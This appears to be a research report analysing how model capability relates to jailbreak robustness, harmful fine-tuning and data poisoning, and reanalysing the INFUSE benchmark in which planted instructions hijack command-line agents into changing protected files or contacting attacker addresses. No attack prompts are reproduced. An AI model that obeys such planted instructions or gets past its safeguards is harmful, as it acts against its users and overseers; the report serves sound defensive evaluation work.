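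They also compared Grok 4.5 with the earlier Grok 4.3. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. If greater capability had made Grok more robust in general, we would expect some improvement in those areas too, so the pattern looks more like the result of targeted work on biology.

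I think the institute is right that safeguards can make an enormous difference even when capability stays the same. Its broader claim that investment matters more than capability is harder to establish, because none of these comparisons is between models that differ in capability but have the same safeguards.

### The same recipe at different sizes

Researchers come closer to that experiment when they test several sizes of model from one family. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that used Pythia, a family of ten open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models share public training data and a consistent training procedure, and none had received safety training.

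Howe and colleagues trained each model to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. They ran automated attacks that changed the text to make the model misclassify it. They counted only cases that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes would not look like vulnerability.

Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost 100 percent of the time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, they succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a word-length comparison task, size made no difference.

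Training the models on attacked examples had a much more consistent effect. On several tasks, five rounds of this adversarial training cut attack success from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. With enough further rounds, attack success fell below 5 percent for models of every size. These results support the institute's view in a setting where the researchers controlled both model size and safety training.

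They also show that "the same safety training" can mean the same number of examples or the same amount of computing power. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power in total because each round took more. The larger model therefore ends up more robust when both train on the same number of examples, but less robust when both have the same computing budget. A researcher who claims to hold safety training fixed should say which of these was fixed.

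Howe and colleagues also tested chat models with safety training, the Instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In these models, robustness to jailbreaks rose steadily with size. They tested each model only on the harmful questions it had refused before the attack, which were 56 percent of the questions for the smallest model and 98 percent for the largest. The smallest model was therefore presumably tested on the questions it was most inclined to refuse, which should have made it look more robust than it was, but it was still the least robust.

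Later studies that tested Qwen2.5 with other attacks include *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), *JailBound* (2026) and Pal's *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026). In the table, 7B means 7 billion parameters.

| Study | What it measured | Result for Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* | Average rounds needed for a successful attack | Rose from 2 at 0.5B to 56 at 32B |
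| *Risk Under Pressure* | Computing power needed for a successful attack | No consistent gain in robustness from size alone (0.5B, 3B and 7B) |
| *JailBound* | Attack success rate | Highest at 14B, lower for smaller and larger models |
| Pal | Attack success rate | 70.8% at 0.5B, 51.2% at 7B, 12.6% at 72B |

Most of these results suggest that the largest Qwen2.5 models are harder to jailbreak, but they disagree about the sizes in between. Pal tested no sizes between 7B and 72B and so could not have found a peak at 14B. *JailBound* found similar peaks in two other families, at 9B for Qwen3.5 and 12B for Gemma. Such a peak could come from a floor effect among the small models or from differences in how the developers trained each size.

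Pal's steep decline may have another cause. The small models were compressed and ran locally, while the large ones ran on hosted services, so size was confounded with compression and hosting. The automated judge also agreed less with a human on the models that were easiest to jailbreak. Under a much stricter scoring rule, the small models (excluding Microsoft's unusually robust Phi-3.5-mini) still averaged about 40 percent, versus 16 percent for the large ones, so judging errors probably don't explain the whole gap.

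Pal also sent the models the same requests without a jailbreak. Adding the jailbreak raised the log-odds of success by 1.7 to 2.9 for all 12 models, with little difference between small and large ones. The larger models therefore seem more likely to refuse even without a jailbreak, and not especially good at resisting jailbreaks.

In comparisons across developers, other differences can easily outweigh size. In Pal's tests, jailbreaks succeeded 25.4 percent of the time against Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 41.0 percent against Mixtral, which has 47 billion. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports 30.8 percent for a 3B Llama model and 62.0 percent for a 7B Mistral model, although two 8B Llama models resisted attacks better than both. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), attacks succeeded at least 97 percent of the time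 against models with 12 billion, 675 billion and a trillion parameters. Rates that close to 100 percent leave little room to detect an effect of size.

### Harmful fine-tuning

Another way to misuse a model is to train it further on harmful examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models learn harmful behaviour more readily. They used 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the same kind of additional training on 5,000 examples, up to 2 percent of which were harmful.

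Their regression modeled the rise in a harmfulness score that runs from 0 to 1, with a separate intercept for each series. After five passes through training data that included answers to harmful requests, the coefficient on the logarithm of model size was 0.063 (*p* = 0.001). If the logarithm is natural, the rise was about 0.15 points larger for a model ten times as large. The coefficient was 0.040 (*p* = 0.022) for politically biased articles and 0.024 (*p* = 0.129) for code with hidden flaws.

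These are averages over the eight series, and one series showed the opposite trend. When Bowen and colleagues gave each series its own slope as well as its own intercept, larger Gemma 2 models appeared less susceptible. The estimated slope for harmful requests was −0.063, with a 96 percent probability that the true slope was negative. They suggest this may be because of how Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models, or because the smallest one was unusually vulnerable. A regression that uses the same slope for all developers would hide an exception like this.

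Some of the average effect may come from capability, because the StrongREJECT score used for harmful requests combines willingness to answer with the quality of the answers. Subtracting each model's score from before the training does not fix this, because a model that refuses nearly everything starts near zero however capable it is. If two models stopped refusing entirely, the one that wrote better answers would seem to have learned more harmful behaviour.

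Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example. That would also explain why Howe and colleagues' larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training. Size may therefore help the developer or the attacker, depending on who supplies the examples. An October 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that poisoning a model's training data may be easier than people had thought.

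### More or less time to reason

Many recent models reason through a problem before answering, and researchers can vary how much they reason. This changes performance without changing the model's training, so it avoids the uncertainty about whether two model sizes had the same training recipe.

OpenAI varied the amount of reasoning done by two of its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that more reasoning generally made them harder to attack, with some exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on open models. More reasoning generally improved their resistance to prompt injection and to attempts to extract secret prompts, but made little difference to how they handled harmful requests.

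This difference makes sense because a model facing a prompt injection has to work out which instructions to follow, and more reasoning can help with that. A harmful request is often easy to recognise, so the outcome depends more on the model's tendency to refuse. A study that averaged results across the two kinds of attack could report a modest benefit from reasoning that was not accurate for either kind.

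The researcher does not fully control how much a model reasons, because an attack can change it. OpenAI's researchers tested one attack designed to make the models think less. It reduced o1-mini's reasoning much more than o1-preview's and made the smaller model more vulnerable. The amount of reasoning that took place is therefore worth reporting along with the setting.

Reasoning time is also an imperfect measure of capability, because some developers train their models to use reasoning to check requests against safety rules. More time may therefore make the safety training more effective. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate standard version is even less informative. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, the standard Kimi K2 was among the easiest of ten models to jailbreak and Kimi K2 Thinking was the hardest, but the two may also differ in training.

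### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones. Howe and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Bowen and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion. Pythia's training is well documented but included no safety training. Qwen2.5 had safety training, but its developer has not fully described it. Neither family allows a clean test of what happens when a company gives models of different sizes the same safety training.

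Open models also lack the external safeguards, such as filters, that many commercial models have. The early version of Astra that rarely refused had its production filters off, so it was not the system that customers would have used. Tests of small open models cannot show whether such filters work better or worse as the underlying model becomes more capable.

The finding that larger models learn more from each example seems the most likely to apply to frontier models, because researchers have seen this in many other kinds of training. The exact success rates probably don't apply.

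A developer could run a much better experiment than outsiders can by training models of three sizes on the same safety examples, then attacking each one with its filters on and off. OpenAI already gave SecureBio versions of Astra with different safeguards, so the remaining step is to do the same with models of several sizes.

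## One published data set worked through the corrections

The *INFUSE* benchmark reports its results in enough detail to try several of these corrections on real data. It tests how often planted instructions hijack agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Researchers at Vanderbilt University gave 19 models 40 harmless jobs, such as fixing a bug or organising files. They wrote 56 attack scenarios and paired each one with the jobs it suited, which produced 26,220 runs without any added defence.

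### Two scores for one run

The researchers scored every run twice. First, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model that is also one of the 19) read the record of the run and judged whether the planted instruction had influenced what the agent did or decided. This score counted partial obedience but not merely noticing the instruction. Then a program checked for the harmful result, such as a change to a protected file or a connection to the attacker's address.

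An agent that tries to obey and fails should count as compromised on the judge's score but not on the mechanical check. The judge's score is therefore closer to propensity, and the mechanical check to propensity multiplied by ability. Neither is a pure measure, because an agent that gives up before it reaches the planted text looks safe on both.

The two scores differed on 10.8 percent of all runs, with and without defences. In 3,367 runs only the judge recorded a compromise, and in 1,022 only the program did. The researchers read 50 of the disagreements. When only the judge recorded a compromise, the agent had usually begun to comply without producing the harmful result. When only the program did, the agent had usually done something it would have done anyway that happened to match the program's pattern.

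The researchers also ran 18 of the models on all 40 jobs without an attack. Anthropic had retired Claude 3 Haiku before they could run it this way. The share of jobs that passed the automated tests is a reasonable measure of capability here because it comes from the same kind of work, in the same software, as the attacked runs. All figures are percentages except the number of attacked runs.

| Model | Attacked runs | Harmless jobs passed | Compromised (judge) | Compromised (mechanical) |
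|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,962 | 10.0 | 29.9 | 16.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,599 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1,599 | 21.2 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,850 | 22.5 | 22.0 | 13.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,977 | 25.0 | 18.7 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,622 | 27.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,960 | 27.5 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 814 | 30.0 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 706 | 30.0 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
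| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,691 | 32.5 | 25.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94 | 32.5 | 20.2 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,832 | 37.5 | 33.8 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 799 | 45.0 | 23.2 | 18.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 | 52.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,599 | 52.5 | 3.2 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 599 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1,599 | 62.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,599 | 62.5 | 12.6 | 19.6 |

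### Two answers from the same runs

The correlations below are this report's calculations from the table, except where credited to *INFUSE*. Across the 18 models, the harmless pass rate has a correlation of 0.03 with the judge's score (95 percent interval −0.44 to 0.49) and 0.53 with the mechanical check (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.80). A researcher with only one of these measures would conclude either that capability makes no difference (judge's score) or that more capable models are more vulnerable (mechanical check).

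Rank correlations give much the same result, at 0.07 and 0.56.

The gap could be real even though the two intervals overlap, because both scores come from the same runs and luck that affects one largely affects the other. A better test is to subtract each model's judge score from its mechanical score and correlate the difference with the pass rate. That correlation is 0.73, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.89, so the mechanical score rises relative to the judge score as models become more capable.

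Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is capable and was by far the easiest model to compromise, the correlations fall to −0.21 and 0.44, and the second interval now includes zero (−0.05 to 0.76). It would be hard to defend dropping a model just because it is unusual, but this one may also have been tested on easier jobs. It has only 599 attacked runs, and by the judge's score, attacks succeeded about 24 percent of the time on average in the first 20 jobs and 12 percent in the last 20. At least 18 models contributed attacked runs to each of the first 20 jobs, but only 12 to 16 contributed to each of the others. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed many of the later jobs, its 41.9 percent is too high to compare fairly with the rest.

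### How much of the gap could be ability?

The gap is in the direction an effect of ability would produce. If capability only helped a model finish what it starts, the mechanical score would rise with capability and the judge's score would not.

Splitting the table in half shows the size of the effect. The nine models with the lowest pass rates average 17.6 percent on the judge's score and 11.3 percent on the mechanical check, a check-to-score ratio of 0.64. The other nine average 21.7 and 20.2 percent, a ratio of 0.93. If the scores measured compliance and completion perfectly, these ratios would measure each group's ability to complete the harmful task.

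They can't be quite that, because for three models the ratio is above 1, and an agent cannot complete more attacks than it goes along with. The mechanical check found a harmful result in 19.6 percent of GPT-5.4's runs, but the judge found a compromise in only 12.6 percent. So in at least 112 of GPT-5.4's runs, the mechanical check must have found a harmful result where the judge found no compromise. The same is true of at least 131 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs. The ratio for the third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is only just above 1.

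Leaving out those three models raises the correlations to 0.50 for the judge's score and 0.76 for the mechanical check. These are not better estimates, because the models were picked by their attack scores, the outcome being explained. But about half of the original gap depends on these three capable models, to which the judge gave low scores. Among the other 15 models, the difference between the scores still has a correlation of 0.60 with the pass rate.

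The harmless jobs are also a poor match for the harmful tasks. The jobs range from one-command fixes to work with many stages, while many of the attacks asked for a single small change. Llama 3.2 3B passed only 10 percent of the jobs, but its mechanical score was more than half its judge's score, so it was probably much better at carrying out attacks than its pass rate suggests. Pass rates on the shortest jobs alone might give a better estimate, but the results table has only each model's average over all 40 jobs.

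Ability probably explains part of the gap, most plausibly among the weaker models, but it cannot explain the results for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. Those results must come from errors in at least one of the scores.

### Mistakes by the judge

To check the judge, three people labelled a sample of 219 runs without seeing its verdicts. Of the 211 runs that could be compared, they found 60 that were compromised. The judge missed 24 of these and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 151. In this sample, its sensitivity (the share of real compromises it catches) was therefore 0.60, and its specificity (the share of uncompromised runs it clears) was 0.91.

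*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction for such errors:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting the average judged rate with these figures raises it from 19.6 to 21.4 percent. The change is small because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, the correction doesn't change the correlation. It subtracts one constant from every rate and divides every result by another, so the points keep their relative positions. A judge that misses 40 percent of compromises can therefore create the gap only if it misses a larger share of them in some models than in others.

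A difference of that kind could reverse the ranking of two models. The judge scored Llama 3.2 3B at 29.9 percent and GPT-5 at 26.3 percent, and the correction raises these rates to 41 and 34 percent. But if the judge caught only 45 percent of GPT-5's compromises, GPT-5's true rate would be 49 percent, making it more vulnerable than Llama.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions. One judge's quality, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In this comparison, applying the same correction to both models could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the judge separately on each model before sharing a correction between them.

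The *INFUSE* sample is too small for that, with about a dozen labelled runs per model. It also isn't representative, because the researchers chose 100 of the 219 runs from cases where three AI judges had disagreed. The error rates above are probably too high for ordinary runs, and for Sonnet 4.6 they can't be right. False alarms alone, at a rate of 9 percent, would exceed the 3.2 percent of runs that the judge flagged, so the formula gives a true rate below zero.

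The evidence is better on whether a different judge would have reordered the models. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored the same 2,996 runs, and the rank correlations between their orderings were 0.92 to 0.95. Their majority verdict also agreed closely with the human labels. GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards OpenAI models, but adding that back to the five in the table only moves the correlation from 0.03 to 0.05. Large errors on a few models are still possible, but two judges from other companies would have to make the same errors.

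That makes false alarms in the mechanical check a serious candidate explanation. A capable agent edits more files and runs more commands while doing legitimate work, so it has more chances to match an attack pattern by accident. This would raise the correlation between the pass rate and the mechanical score without any additional harm. The 50 disagreements that the researchers read fit this explanation, but the researchers do not report how such accidents were spread across models. Human labels for the GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 runs where only the mechanical check flagged a compromise would provide strong evidence for or against it.

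### A cost cap and a model with 94 runs

Claude Sonnet 4.6 needs removing for a different reason. Each job had a spending limit, usually about $1.50, and Sonnet's runs often hit it and stopped. *INFUSE* warns that Sonnet's low score on the judge's measure comes from these truncated runs, not robustness. Truncation may also have lowered its pass rate, so both values could be wrong. Without Sonnet, the correlations rise to 0.16 and 0.60.

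A dollar limit stops an expensive model sooner than a cheap one, and expensive models tend to be more capable. A different limit may have affected the less capable models. The researchers ran most of the open models with a context window of only about 8,000 tokens, while most of the commercial models had at least 128,000. A small open model could therefore have failed a job, or lost track of a planted instruction, because the text no longer fit in its window.

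Gemini 3 Flash has only 94 attacked runs, so its judge score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1 for a typical model in the table. Dropping the model leaves the correlations at 0.03 and 0.54. This makes little difference because the model's pass rate is close to the average, so it has almost no effect on the correlation with the judge's score. If that score had been 5 or 40 percent, the correlation would have been about 0.05 or 0.01, respectively.

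The pass rates are much noisier than most of the attack scores, because each one is based on only 40 jobs. If those jobs are like a random sample from a larger set, chance accounts for about a fifth of the variance in pass rates. Correcting for noise in both scores raises the correlation with the mechanical check from 0.53 to about 0.61, and its interval widens to between 0.10 and 0.91. The other correlation stays close to zero, at 0.04.

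### Within six families

The 18 models come from six families: two Llama models, two Gemma, three Qwen, five GPT, two Claude and four Gemini. Subtracting each family's averages from its models' scores raises the correlations to 0.37 for the judge's score and 0.72 for the mechanical check. Calculating six sets of averages uses up information, so the standard error rises from 1/√15 to 1/√10. The intervals are −0.23 to 0.77 and 0.28 to 0.91.

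This is the strongest evidence in the data that more capable models are easier to attack, but it depends on very few models. The GPT and Gemini families account for 96 percent of the within-family variation in pass rates. The two Claude models passed the same share of jobs, so they contribute none. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the within-family correlations are 0.20 and 0.67.

Models in the same family can also be trained differently. The GPT models run from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released years apart and surely trained in very different ways. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 have the same pass rate, yet the judge found more than twice as many compromises in GPT-5. In the smaller families, the larger Llama and Gemma models were harder to attack than the smaller ones, but the larger Qwen2.5 model was easier to attack.

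Similarity within model families does not reduce the effective sample size much here. On the mechanical check, models from the same family scored no more alike than models from different families, so the design effect is close to 1. That estimate is rough because there are only six families.

### The MMLU-Pro plot and the length of runs

*INFUSE* reports a correlation of −0.28 between the judge's score and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that more capable models are slightly harder to attack. The plot shows 16 models and leaves out GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. With 16 models, the confidence interval is −0.68 to 0.25.

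Omitting GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 matters because they had the highest pass rates in the study. Leaving them out narrows the range of capability, and the usual correction for a narrow range would strengthen the correlation to about −0.32 (taking the spread of pass rates as a guide to the spread of MMLU-Pro scores). But that correction assumes that the missing models lie around the same line as the others. Their attack scores are available, and they average 19.5 percent on the judge's score, almost exactly the average for all the models. If they also did well on MMLU-Pro, adding them would pull the correlation towards zero instead of strengthening it.

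The choice of capability score seems to explain most of why MMLU-Pro gives a negative correlation and the harmless jobs give none. The omissions do not explain the difference, since the pass rate's correlation with the judge's score is 0.05 even among the 15 plotted models that have a pass rate. Answering exam questions and getting work done at a command line are different skills, and with so few models that is enough to change the correlation's sign.

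The researchers also compared the judge's score with the average length of a model's runs on the harmless jobs. Models that took more steps tended to be compromised more often (*r* of about 0.50, with a confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.81 for 15 models). A natural explanation is that reading more files gives planted instructions more chances to work.

Longer runs by the same model were not compromised more often, as they should have been if that were the whole explanation. Across 21,532 runs, the correlation between run length and compromise was about 0.00 after subtracting each model's own average. The link across models is therefore more likely to come from other differences between them, such as how thoroughly they were trained to follow instructions. The within-model figure isn't conclusive, though, because it mixes easy and hard jobs, and an attack can itself shorten or lengthen a run.

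### The effect of each step

The table gives each correlation and its 95 percent interval, for both the judge's score and the mechanical check. Capability means the harmless pass rate in every row except the one for MMLU-Pro.

| Step | Models | Judge's score | Mechanical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18 | 0.03 [−0.44, 0.49] | 0.53 [0.09, 0.80] |
| Drop Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (influential) | 17 | −0.21 [−0.63, 0.30] | 0.44 [−0.05, 0.76] |
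| Drop Claude Sonnet 4.6 (cost cap) | 17 | 0.16 [−0.34, 0.60] | 0.60 [0.16, 0.84] |
| Drop Gemini 3 Flash (94 runs) | 17 | 0.03 [−0.45, 0.51] | 0.54 [0.07, 0.81] |
| Correct for noise in the scores | 18 | 0.04 [−0.50, 0.56] | 0.61 [0.10, 0.91] |
| Compare within families | 18 | 0.37 [−0.23, 0.77] | 0.72 [0.28, 0.91] |
| Drop Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, then compare within families | 16 | 0.35 [−0.32, 0.78] | 0.71 [0.19, 0.92] |
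| Use MMLU-Pro (*INFUSE*'s own figure) | 16 | −0.28 [−0.68, 0.25] | not reported |

The correlation with the mechanical check is positive in every row where it is available. The correlation with the judge's score changes sign across rows, and its interval always includes zero. The choice of score affects the correlation more than any single correction does, though comparing within families has nearly as large an effect on the judge's score.

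### Corrections that these data cannot support

The results don't include which models developers held back, so there is no way to correct for release decisions. Under the invented release rules from earlier, the 0.53 would become −0.12 with the trade-off rule and 0.80 with the matching rule.

The researchers wrote all 56 attack scenarios by hand and did not adapt them to each model, so the results cannot show how capability relates to vulnerability when the attacker responds to failure. The results are also specific to one piece of agent software. When the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22 percent worked again, ranging from 9 to 36 percent depending on the model and tool. The repeats covered only attacks that had already worked, and only five of the 18 models, so they are too limited to rank all 18 again.

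Propensity cannot be separated from ability without a record of what each agent attempted, which the data set lacks. Refusals can't replace that record because no model refused in more than 1 percent of runs. The data set also lacks a measure of each developer's spending on safeguards and a set of models that differ in capability but share the same safety training.

The uneven mix of jobs and attacks is the one problem that more work on the same data could fix. The records of individual runs are public, so anyone can restrict the comparison to the combinations of job and attack that every model faced, or fit a model that allows for the difficulty of each combination. A panel of judges could also use the records to rescore the runs of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6.
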